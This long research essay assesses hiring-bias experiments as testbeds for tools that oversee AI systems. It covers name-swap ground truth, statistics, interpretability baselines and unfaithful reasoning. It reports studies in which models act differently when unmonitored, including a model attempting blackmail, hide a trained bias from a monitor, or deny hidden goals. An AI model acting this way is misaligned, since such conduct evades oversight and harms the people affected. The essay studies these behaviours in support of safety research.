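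Carlsmith describes a similar strategy for oversight research in general. Experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy and futurism, where ground truth is difficult to obtain, so researchers can study other fields and hope that the lessons generalize. Lessons from bias may not generalize, because the manager lacks only a piece of information and would recognize the problem on seeing the second résumé, whereas the eight-year-old could read all of the company's accounts and still not know whom to trust. An experiment on bias can test a tool that provides missing information, such as whether race affected a decision, but it is a poor test of a tool meant to help people evaluate work they don't understand.

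## The middle view: failures teach more than successes

Someone can accept these objections and still want to know how well a method works on bias. If a tool for reading activations can't detect that a screening model is using gender, it is unlikely to find a hidden plan in a more capable system. Success at detecting gender would still leave most of the hard questions open. On this middle view, experiments on bias can rule methods out and check that parts of a method work, but they can't show that a method is fit for use on a system that might be scheming.

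Marks makes a similar argument about his vault example in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. He thinks any useful interpretability tool should be able to detect that a classifier depends on the cameras. If the tools can't, he would worry that they will struggle everywhere else. Gender is an even easier test, so a failure there would be more worrying.

When a test is deliberately hard, successes teach more than failures. *Three types of model organism* describes "worst-case" models, which researchers train to make a safety problem as difficult as possible. If a method works on one of them, it should also work on an easier real case, while a failure may only mean that the test was too harsh. One commenter thought it was bad security practice to hope that such a test is harder than reality. Bias is an easier problem than scheming, so success on bias counts for less than success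 on a worst-case model.

### Working as intended and beating simpler methods

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critic showed that deleting gendered words did about as well as Marks's technique for removing gender from a profession classifier, and argued that the task was too simple to be a good testbed. Marks then distinguished two things that researchers can learn from trying a method on a practical task.

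Researchers can learn whether the method works as intended. Marks's technique switches off internal features related to gender. It could have failed if enough information about gender had remained elsewhere in the network for the classifier to relearn the same shortcut, but that didn't happen. Researchers can also learn whether the method beats its baselines, the simpler methods people could use instead. Marks accepted that the word-deletion result counted against his technique here.

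Marks thinks people underrate the comparison with a baseline like word deletion when they dismiss it because it would obviously fail on harder problems. A sophisticated method may succeed on the easy problem only because it amounts to the baseline, and then it will fail on the harder problem too. Marks's *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) gives the example of saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's classification. The maps look convincing when they pick out a bird's eye and beak, but they looked just as convincing when researchers applied the technique to an untrained network with random weights. The technique may have been finding edges in the picture, which requires no insight into the network.

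Marks therefore wants interpretability researchers to beat the best alternative in a "fair fight". For example, a technique that uses data about honesty to make a model more honest should beat both telling the model to be honest and training it on the same data. The task can be a toy problem. If a method solves one that nothing else can, the insight behind it is less likely to be an illusion.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders failed to beat simple baselines in large evaluations of detecting concepts and steering models, and that a team at Google DeepMind then gave research on them a lower priority.

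The two kinds of failure have different consequences for a testbed. If a method can't remove gender from a classifier even when researchers know that gender is the problem, one of its parts is broken, and the method will probably need that part elsewhere. A method that works but only ties with word deletion may still be useful where there are no words to delete, but the tie removes most of the reason to believe that it does more than word deletion.

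### What a pass and a failure are worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate methods, and 200 of them would work on the hard problem, such as detecting a scheming system. Those 200 methods each have a 95% chance of passing the bias test, while the others each have a 70% chance because bias is an easier problem.

Of the 200 good methods, 190 pass, as do 560 of the 800 bad ones. Since 190 of the 750 passes are good methods, a pass raises the chance that a method would work from 20% to about 25%. The 250 failures include only 10 good methods, so a failure lowers the chance to 4%.

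The same calculation is shorter with odds. A result multiplies the odds that a method is good by

P(result | good) / P(result | bad).

The odds that a method is good start at 1 to 4. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. A failure is more informative in this example because nearly every good method passes, so a method that fails is probably a bad one. But methods pass three quarters of the time, and the researchers will learn very little from those results.

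Now suppose that the test is stricter and only 30% of the bad methods pass. Of the 430 methods that pass, 240 are bad, so a pass raises the chance that a method is good from 20% to about 44%. A failure lowers it to just under 2%. The good methods pass at the same rate as before. The whole improvement comes from failing more of the bad ones, so how useful a bias test is depends on how well it does that.

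Many bias tests are poor at detecting bad methods. Models showed almost no bias on the simple hiring prompts used in earlier research, so a method that did nothing would have passed. A method that reverses a stereotype would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only the answers that avoid the stereotype. Realistic prompts and a measure that penalizes bias in either direction would detect more bad methods.

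Other testbeds have the same weakness. In *Testbed evals*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes TrojAI, a seemingly good interpretability benchmark in which methods have to find harmful triggers planted in a model. One method did well by searching for simple patterns in the input, because most of the planted triggers happened to be simple. Clymer recommends designing testbeds that are hard to game in this way and that vary every feature irrelevant to the analogy with the real problem.

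Variety also determines how much researchers learn from repeating a test. If a method passes three tests like the first one above, and the results are independent, its chance of working rises from 20% to about 38%. Three hiring prompts that differ only in the company's name are far from independent, because a method that exploits a quirk of résumés will pass all three. The second and third passes will then add almost no evidence.

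### What each method needs from a testbed

Tools that read a model's internal features need a problem that people can't settle by watching what the model does, and a feature that people can recognize. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that ordinary training usually works better than interpretability on faults that are easy to elicit and detect, and that interpretability is more promising when researchers can't get the right data. His example is a pneumonia classifier trained on data where all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all the others come from a second. The classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between them.

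Gender meets both conditions when researchers withhold the examples that would separate it from profession. Hiring bias meets the first condition less well, since anyone can expose it by swapping names and then train the model on the results. Marks left the hiring study off his list of recommended problems, partly because he was less confident that he had considered every strong baseline. Karvonen acknowledged in the comments on *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought* that he hadn't compared activation editing with further training. He suspected that further training would need a more complex dataset, because the models were already unbiased on the simple one he had used to find the directions for race and gender.

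A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning needs misbehavior that the model has to work out in writing, and bias usually doesn't require that. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers (the correlation was below 0.6 in most cases). An experiment on bias can therefore show that a model may decide unfairly even when its reasoning looks innocent, but not how often a monitor would catch an escape plan. Bias more closely resembles sabotage that requires little planning. For example, an AI system assigned to safety research could pick poor settings for an experiment, or ignore a promising idea, without writing down why.

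**Training on feedback.** A testbed for this technique needs a deeply ingrained habit and a reliable way to score it. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cautions that faults researchers deliberately train into a model may be too shallow, since simple methods sometimes remove them. It suggests working on habits that models already have. Researchers would collect a few examples of a model cheating to get a good evaluation, train against them, and measure whether the model cheats less in general or only in very similar cases. If the training needs a huge number of examples to have a general effect, that would be a reason to be less optimistic about training away scheming.

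Redwood's examples are reward hacking and sycophancy, but the same design would suit bias. Researchers could correct a model on some hiring decisions and then check its decisions about loans. Bias meets both conditions fairly well, because nobody planted it and pairs of résumés make it easy to score. A success would still be weak evidence about scheming, because a biased model has no reason to behave well during training and then revert afterward.

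Bias supplies almost nothing that methods for detecting a model that resists need. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, Clymer separates models that intelligently hide their bad behavior from models with other faults, which people can study with ordinary evaluations. To test a detector for hiding, he wants a model that has an unwanted goal, behaves well when it believes its developers are watching, and misbehaves much more often when it believes they aren't, across many different situations. Ideally, nobody has trained it to hide, because a model trained to hide may have learned only a shallow response to a cue.

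These conditions are hard to meet even on purpose. Clymer's team told models whether anyone was monitoring them. One model, whose instructions gave it the goal of advancing American interests, attempted blackmail 60% of the time when told that nobody was monitoring it and still 40% of the time when told that somebody was. Clymer concluded that the models were too artificial for him to expect the results to carry over to powerful systems. Hiring bias is a more realistic test case, but it involves no hiding to detect.

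### When a good method fails on bias

The probability example assumed that 95% of the methods that would work on the hard problem also work on bias. A critic can reject this number because deliberate misbehavior may leave clearer traces inside a model than a habit such as bias does. A method could then fail on bias and still detect a scheming model.

Marks gives one reason to expect this. A model that fakes good behavior until it can take over has to consider whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion, which an honest model doesn't need to do. A biased model, by contrast, might give applicants with certain names slightly lower scores without representing anything like "I am discriminating".

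Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw a related distinction between strategic deception and reflex. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, whereas an opossum that plays dead follows an instinct. The two may have little in common internally, so a detector that catches every instance of strategic deception might miss reflexes. In one example involving bias, researchers rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues don't know whether a deception detector should respond to this model. They suspect that it learned a reflex, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

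There is now some evidence that a model's deliberate falsehoods can be detected from its activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read another model's activations, on about 153,000 transcripts. The probes learned to detect statements that a model believes to be false. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

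This result supports the critic. If a screening model doesn't know that race affected its decision, it isn't lying when it says the decision was fair. A probe for lies could miss every biased decision and still catch the model with the hidden goal. Earlier probes had failed in the same setting, so the result also shows that a failure may count only against one version of a method.

This evidence has a weakness. Researchers usually create hidden behavior by giving a finished model extra training, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) notes that this may make the behavior unrealistically easy to find. A goal that developed during a system's original training might be harder to detect.

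The objection is also much weaker for tools that look for a particular concept. Karvonen and Marks changed models' hiring decisions by editing directions for race and gender, so those models contained traces of both that a tool could find. If a tool meant to reveal which concepts affect a decision misses gender in such a model, researchers can't blame the failure on the absence of deception.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 75% of the good methods pass on bias, while 70% of the bad ones still do. A failure then lowers the chance that a method would work from 20% to about 17%, and a pass raises it to about 21%, so the experiment is hardly worth running. Testing a probe for lies on bias may well be this uninformative. A tool for tracing a known concept is probably closer to the original example, where a failure lowered the chance to 4%.

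## Does swapping a name on a résumé provide ground truth?

Researchers can't tell whether a tool has correctly detected gender bias in a hiring decision without an independent way to check. They usually rely on counterfactual pairs, such as the same application under two different names. If the decision changes, the name seems to be the only possible cause.

### From employers to language models

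In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan used an earlier version of this method on employers. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. To find names that signal race, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for those much more common among white babies than Black babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not recognized as Black by many people.

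Each employer usually received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and the researchers randomly chose one from each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. Applicants with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Random assignment made the two sets of résumés equally good on average, so the gap of 3.2 percentage points must be due to the names or to chance.

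Employers favored the white applicants for 8.4% of the advertisements and the Black applicants for 3.5%. No employer saw the same résumé under two names, so an employer who called only a white applicant may have cared about the name or simply preferred the work history. The experiment therefore shows that names affected employers as a group, but it can't identify which employers were biased.

A language model can judge each version without having seen the other. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0 this way on 70 kinds of decision, from job offers and mortgages to parole. A language model wrote each case with blanks for the person's age, race and gender, and a "yes" was always good for the person. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups across the 70 decisions gave 9,450 questions.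 In another set of questions, a name and pronouns replaced the explicit race and gender. A language model also filled in the blanks and smoothed the grammar, so two versions of a case could have differed slightly in wording too.

Tamkin and colleagues used the probability p that the model gave to "yes" as its next word (as a share of "yes" and "no" together), rather than counting its answers. They converted p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is the average difference in log odds between its members and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. If the baseline applicant has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means that a member of the group has a 73% chance. Claude favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the baseline, and disfavored people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when only a name signaled it, and the effect for Black names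 was no longer statistically significant.

### Counting changed decisions

Karvonen and Marks compared final decisions instead, because those determine who gets an interview. Suppose a model judges n résumés under two names. Let a be the number that pass under both names, b the number that pass only under the first, and c the number that pass only under the second. The estimated effect of the name is the difference between the two interview rates:

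(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

In an invented example, the model screens 1,000 résumés, each under two names. It accepts 440 under both names, 80 only under the first and 20 only under the second, and rejects the other 460 under both. The interview rates are 52% for the first name and 46% for the second, a gap of 6 percentage points.

Only the 100 changed decisions affect the gap. If the name made no difference, about half should change in each direction. Karvonen and Marks check this with McNemar's test, which in its basic form calculates (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of decisions that changed in each direction. Here that is 60²/100 = 36, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

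Matching also makes the estimate more precise, because a strong résumé is strong under both names. The 95% margin of error in this example is about 1.9 points. If a different group of 1,000 people had applied under each name, with the same interview rates, the margin would be about 4.4 points.

### From changed decisions to an answer key

Researchers can also use these pairs to test an overseer that sees only one version of each résumé and has to determine whether the name affected the decision. They can check its answers against the 100 decisions that changed.

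Suppose the overseer flags 70 of the 100 changed decisions and 45 of the 900 unchanged ones. It has caught 70% of the changed decisions and raised false alarms on 5% of the unchanged ones. Both numbers are needed because an overseer that never flagged anything would agree with the answer key 90% of the time.

The key is correct only if the name caused the changes. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a "yes" one time and a "no" the next. If the researchers reran all 1,000 résumés unchanged under the first name and 40 decisions changed, they should expect about 40 of the 100 changes in the original comparison to have nothing to do with the name. In the simplest case, chance produces 20 changes in each direction and the name produces the other 60, all in favor of the first name, which gives the 80 and 20 in the example.

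The gap is still 6 points because the chance changes cancel out, but about 40 of the 100 cases marked as biased in the answer key are wrong, and nobody can tell which ones. A perfect overseer would flag only the 60 real cases and would appear to have missed 40% of the bias.

Running each prompt many times would help. If a résumé passes 18 times out of 20 under one name and 6 out of 20 under the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. When the model answers with a single word, researchers can avoid the reruns by comparing the probability of "yes" under each name, as Tamkin and colleagues did. This is harder if the model reasons in writing first, because the probability then depends on reasoning that can change from run to run.

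Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities wouldn't show which individual decisions depended on the name. If a model accepts a résumé 55% of the time under one name and 45% under the other, the name clearly matters. But it may have made the difference in only 10 of every 55 acceptances under the favored name, and further reruns can't show which 10. A better answer key would record how much the name changes each résumé's chance of acceptance, and researchers would score the overseer on how well it estimates that change.

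Karvonen and Marks took 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal and checked whether the model mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning. They don't mention rerunning identical prompts in the first version of their paper, so some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance. In the example they print, the model accepts Tamika Williams and rejects Todd Baker. Those names signal a different race and a different gender, so even if the names caused the difference, the example doesn't show which attribute mattered.

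### Near zero in simple prompts, up to 12 points in realistic ones

These problems affect the answer key much more than the overall gaps, which are the hiring study's main result. Karvonen and Marks began with 120 real résumés from the information technology category of an earlier dataset and removed nine very long ones to save memory. They told each model to act as a screening agent and gave it one of four instructions against bias. One briefly reminded it that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Tamkin and colleagues, warned against both favoring and disfavoring historically disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to look for hidden assumptions, and the fourth explained at length why hiring should be neutral. The main results average the gaps over all four instructions.

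In the simple setting, those average gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name (Meta, General Motors or Palantir), a description of its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes the job's location. In some prompts, they also wrote that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interview slots and that only the top 10% should get through.

The table gives averages calculated from Karvonen and Marks's data for four open models, before and after the researchers added Meta's details. A positive gap means the model selected Black applicants for interviews more often than white ones.

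| Model | Interview rate, simple | Race gap, simple | Interview rate, with Meta's details | Race gap, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 points | 80% | 2.1 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 points | 83% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 points | 53% | 10.3 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 points | 40% | 11.6 points |

With the same details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. The gaps varied a lot depending on the instruction. Mistral's race gap was about 4 points with the warning from Tamkin and colleagues and about 15 with the instruction to look for hidden assumptions. Asking the commercial models to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering shrank their race gaps, but the gaps grew again when the prompt required candidates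 to be in the top 10%.

Meta's careers page has passages about people from varied backgrounds, which might have led the models to favor Black applicants and women. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages and found gaps of similar size. The bias was also in the same direction when they used Palantir's culture page and a job in Texas.

Selectivity may also explain part of the result. In the table, the two models with the largest gaps had become much more selective. When a model selects 95% of applicants for interviews, few are borderline, so a small bias changes few decisions. Tamkin and colleagues used log odds for this reason. On that scale, a score of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Some of the models may therefore have been biased in the simple setting with little effect on their interview rates. Selectivity could also help explain why bias often rose when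 the prompt asked for the top 10%, a result that had puzzled one of the researchers.

Selectivity can't explain all of the difference in race gaps between the two settings. With one instruction in the simple setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected about 82% of applicants for interviews, with a race gap of 1.4 points. With Meta's details and a different instruction, it again selected about 82%, but the gap was 7.5 points. Comparing probabilities in both settings would show more clearly how much of the bias the added details created.

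The realistic prompts also hardly described the job or its requirements, unlike real ones, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*. One of the researchers agreed. He had considered adding job descriptions, but the résumés covered such a wide range of skills and experience that most applicants would have been a poor match for any one job. A model given so little information about what the employer needs may give more weight to a name, so the gaps could be smaller with a full job description.

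### Colleges instead of names

To signal race without using names, Karvonen and Marks added a line to résumés that described the applicant as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". They chose historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) and predominantly white ones (Georgetown or Emory) of broadly similar academic standing in the same regions. When the prompt included details about Meta, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral selected applicants from the historically Black colleges for interviews about 7.6 percentage points more often.

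Changing the college on a résumé to signal race provides worse ground truth than swapping the name. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college, so replacing it with Emory changes what the model can infer about gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered signaling race through membership of a minority group but chose names because they thought an affiliation was especially likely to convey more than race.

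Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that race mattered comes from editing the models' activations. They computed a direction for race from a separate dataset that contained none of these colleges, and removing its influence greatly reduced the gap. This is good evidence that the models connected the colleges with race, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributed, since the edit could also have weakened other concepts the models associate with race.

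### What else a name signals

Names have some of the same problems as colleges. In Massachusetts birth records, 92% of the white girls with names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of the Black girls. An employer who passed over a résumé with the name Lakisha might have been reacting to the applicant's presumed social class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class explained the racial gap in callbacks by comparing names within each race. If it did, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. But résumés with the name Aisha received callbacks 2.2% of the time and those with the name Latonya 9.1%, although 77% of Aishas had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 31% of Latonyas. Callbacks were negatively correlated with mothers' education among white women, Black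 women, white men and Black men. None of the four correlations was statistically significant, and each covered at most nine names, so the test makes class a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Class is also an unlikely explanation for the direction of the bias in the hiring models. If the models marked applicants down for names that sound working-class, Black applicants should have been at a disadvantage. A model could instead favor applicants whose names suggest a disadvantaged background, but the Chilean surname study found no consistent effect of class on decisions for the models and names it tested.

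Names also signal age, which is easier to overlook. The names Bertrand and Mullainathan used, including Tamika, Todd, Williams and Baker, come from birth records of people who were in their twenties when employers read the résumés and are around 50 now. If researchers compared Todd with a name that became popular in the 1990s, they would change the applicant's apparent age along with race or gender. This could matter, since Claude 2.0 gave older people less favorable decisions. Tamkin and colleagues addressed the problem by stating the person's age even when a name signaled race. Employment dates on a real résumé help in the same way.

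A name can also be too weak a signal of race. Human raters correctly identified the race of every white and Asian name that Tamkin and colleagues showed them, but only 58% of the Black names. The model may have shown no significant effect for Black names because it didn't associate them with Black people, rather than because it treated Black and white people equally. Models may recognize names better or worse than the raters did, so researchers should ask each model which race it associates with a name before using that name in a test.

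### Whether anyone can swap race

Even a perfectly chosen name leaves a philosophical problem, because anyone who uses counterfactual pairs seems to assume that a person's race could be different while everything else stayed the same. Courts have made the same assumption. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts that the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a court ruling. According to that ruling, the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race and nothing else had differed.

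The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Her objection would apply even if somebody could change a person's race, for example at the moment of a police stop, whereas critics had mostly made the narrower objection that nobody can. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) explains part of her objection: race is a social category, bound up with things like where people live and how others treat them. If we imagine changing race while holding all of that fixed, we treat race as little more than skin color, and we may no longer be asking about race.

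Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that, like "cruel", both describes an action and evaluates it. Knowing what caused an action isn't enough to decide whether it is cruel. For discrimination, she thinks we need an account of the social meanings and practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires given those meanings, neither of which we can get by comparing two interview rates.

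Other philosophers defend the causal approach, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites work on both sides. A common reply is that experiments on names need to change only what the decision-maker believes about a person's race, not the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view among researchers who study causation, but they question equating an effect of perceived race with racial discrimination.

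Researchers can avoid much of this dispute when testing an overseer. The model receives only text, so they can change the name while keeping every other word the same. They can then check whether the change affected the decision without settling whether the effect counts as discrimination. An overseer that reports no effect is wrong if changing the name lowered the model's probability of a "yes" from 90% to 30%.

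### Testing an overseer with names

The objections matter again if the overseer has to say why the name made a difference. If a tool finds that a feature for social class lowered an applicant's score, but the answer key lists race as the cause, the tool may still be right. A fairer test would use many names for each group and also swap names within a group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes as many decisions as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the model is probably sensitive to small changes in the text, and not necessarily to race. Researchers could also state the applicant's race outright in some versions. If a tool reports race for those versions and for swaps between groups, but not when Anne replaces Emily, it is probably detecting what its users want it to detect.

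Swapping names can also miss bias. A résumé that lists Howard University still suggests a Black applicant after researchers change the name to Todd Baker. If the model infers race from the college, its decision may be the same under both names, and researchers would wrongly conclude that race had no effect. They would then count an overseer's correct flag as a false alarm. Researchers could reduce this problem by first removing other clues to race, but this would make the résumés less realistic.

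The pairs also don't show what the model should have decided. If it accepts Tamika and rejects Todd because of their names, it has treated equal applicants unequally, but both may deserve an interview, or neither. Tamkin and colleagues say that their cases are subjective and have no ground-truth answers. Name swaps can therefore test an overseer that reports when a name influenced a decision, but testing one that replaces bad decisions with better ones requires separate evidence about who is qualified.

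## Is hidden bias like hidden intent?

When swapped names show that race or gender affected a model's decisions, researchers can check whether its written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it states the factors that drove the answer. Karvonen and Marks did this in the conditions where their models were clearly biased, searching more than 1,000 responses for keywords and having GPT-4o review the reasoning. Neither the keyword search nor GPT-4o found any response that mentioned race or gender as a factor.

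Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that models trained to reason before answering mention planted hints significantly more often than other models do. This gave some reason to expect Claude 4 Sonnet to mention demographic signals that affected its decisions. But in a setting where it favored Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 percentage points, its reasoning didn't acknowledge the demographic signal on any of the 63 résumés where the decision flipped.

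Finding no mentions in 63 cases is strong evidence that such mentions are rare, but not that they never happen. If the cases are independent, a model that mentioned race or gender just under 5% of the time would still produce no mentions in one out of twenty samples of this size. If a decision flipped only by chance, there was no influence of race or gender for the reasoning to omit. The larger set of 1,000 responses adds less evidence than its size suggests, because with gaps of about 10 points, the name would have made no difference to most of them.

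### Planted hints and trained biases

An earlier paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), found similar omissions when it tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on questions that invite stereotypes. Each question included weak evidence about two people, and a second version swapped which person the evidence described. The models sometimes chose the stereotyped person both times, justifying each choice with whatever evidence was available and not mentioning the stereotype.

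Most later studies planted a hint in the prompt, which makes the influence easier to identify. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. Under ordinary conditions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

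The experiment doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about it, so a model could have found it by rereading. The 20.7% also covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a network, so any explanation has to be selective. If a model leaves out the hint for this reason, it should mention it in some of its explanations when researchers ask for many. Zaman and Srivastava therefore took 128 samples per question from three small models. If n of the samples follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance that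 at least one of k explanations mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 explanations and the hint about a Stanford professor, this chance came close to 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares next to an answer, extra samples hardly helped.

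A figure near 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A monitor usually reads only one explanation, so it would miss the hint 87% of the time.

The loan model that researchers trained to favor Canadians shows how a factor can shape an argument without appearing in it. After training, about 99.5% of the model's decisions followed the applicant's nationality. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 44% of its responses, usually in a summary of the application, but the model never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 a year. The model approved the loan when he was Canadian, dismissing the shortfall as no major concern, but rejected it when he was American, calling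 the risk of default relatively high.

The researchers then took reasoning that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again from the old reasoning. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. This suggests that nationality affected the decisions mainly by slanting the reasoning. However, many of these texts ended with a near-verdict, such as that the applicant was likely to repay the loan, which left the model little to decide. A monitor that read only one of the texts would find a plausible argument, but it could notice the double standard if it read the matching pair.

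### Searching for biases that models don't state

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for double standards of this kind without deciding in advance which factors to test. Its automated search is the one that found an effect of Spanish fluency. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes concepts that might matter, without seeing how the tested model responds to them. For each concept, it writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it. Another model checks whether the versions differ in other ways, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed concepts.

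The tested model then decides on both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues count a concept as an unstated bias if it meets two conditions:

- The decisions that flip go significantly more often in one direction than in the other, after a correction for the number of concepts tested.
- The model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs whose decisions flipped.

A response counts as citing a fact from the application if it dismisses the fact as "not a factor", but not if it merely repeats it. Because of the 30% threshold, an "unstated" bias may still appear in some of the reasoning. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion rather than a majority one, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

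The search covered seven models and used the résumés from the earlier hiring study, this time with a job description. It found unstated bias in favor of women in five of the models and in favor of applicants with Black-sounding names in five. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than most of those Karvonen and Marks had found, perhaps because the models reasoned before they decided.

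When the hiring task signaled race most directly, six of the seven models cited it so often that Arcuschin and colleagues excluded them from that version. They excluded no models for this reason in the reported versions that changed only names, the method Karvonen and Marks usually used to signal race. Whether a model mentions race may therefore depend partly on how openly the application reveals it. The number of citations counted also depends on the program that detects them, which agreed with human annotators 84% of the time and tended to find too many.

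Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race openly much more often than the other models. One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, and one response noted that an applicant named Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. Grok's responses counted such facts in the applicant's favor in university admissions but described them as irrelevant in loan decisions.

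This kind of openness helps a monitor only if it is accurate. If a model writes that race is irrelevant but race still shifts its decisions, the false statement could mislead a reader more than silence would. However, Grok showed no significant effect for many of the concepts that counted as unstated biases in other models, so at least some of its disclaimers may have been true.

### Rejecting a stereotype and applying it

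Models can also reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still apply it. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai et al., 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect groups with ideas. In one version, a model has to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each word in a list about home and work. Models that appeared unbiased on direct questions still showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

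*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared what models say about Black people with how they respond to text in African American English. Models trained on human feedback described Black people favorably when asked about them explicitly. When the models saw only the dialect, they associated the speaker with unfavorable traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict the speaker and sentence them to death. This bias is in the opposite direction from the one in the hiring experiments, so models may respond differently to a dialect than to a name.

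Training offers a simpler explanation than hypocrisy for this gap between a model's words and its decisions. People who rate a model's answers can easily see an openly racist statement and mark it down, but they can't tell from a single answer that a dialect made the model harsher. Training may therefore remove the statement and leave the effect. The same could happen with more dangerous behavior. Training against suspicious statements might leave a system with innocent-looking reasoning even if it had never tried to hide anything. This is a better reason to compare bias with hidden misalignment than any supposed resemblance between their motives.

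*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models reasoned before answering, indirect social bias fell in some model families, but associations between ordinary words stayed the same. A possible explanation is that reasoning leads models to apply values their training emphasized, and developers never trained them to avoid the ordinary associations.

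But reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that it didn't improve the benchmark performance of two models, Qwen32B and QwQ, or the way their internal states encoded gender bias. A neutral explanation could therefore come from a model that has corrected its bias or from one that still has it, and a monitor that reads only the explanation can't distinguish the two.

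### Leaving something out and deceiving

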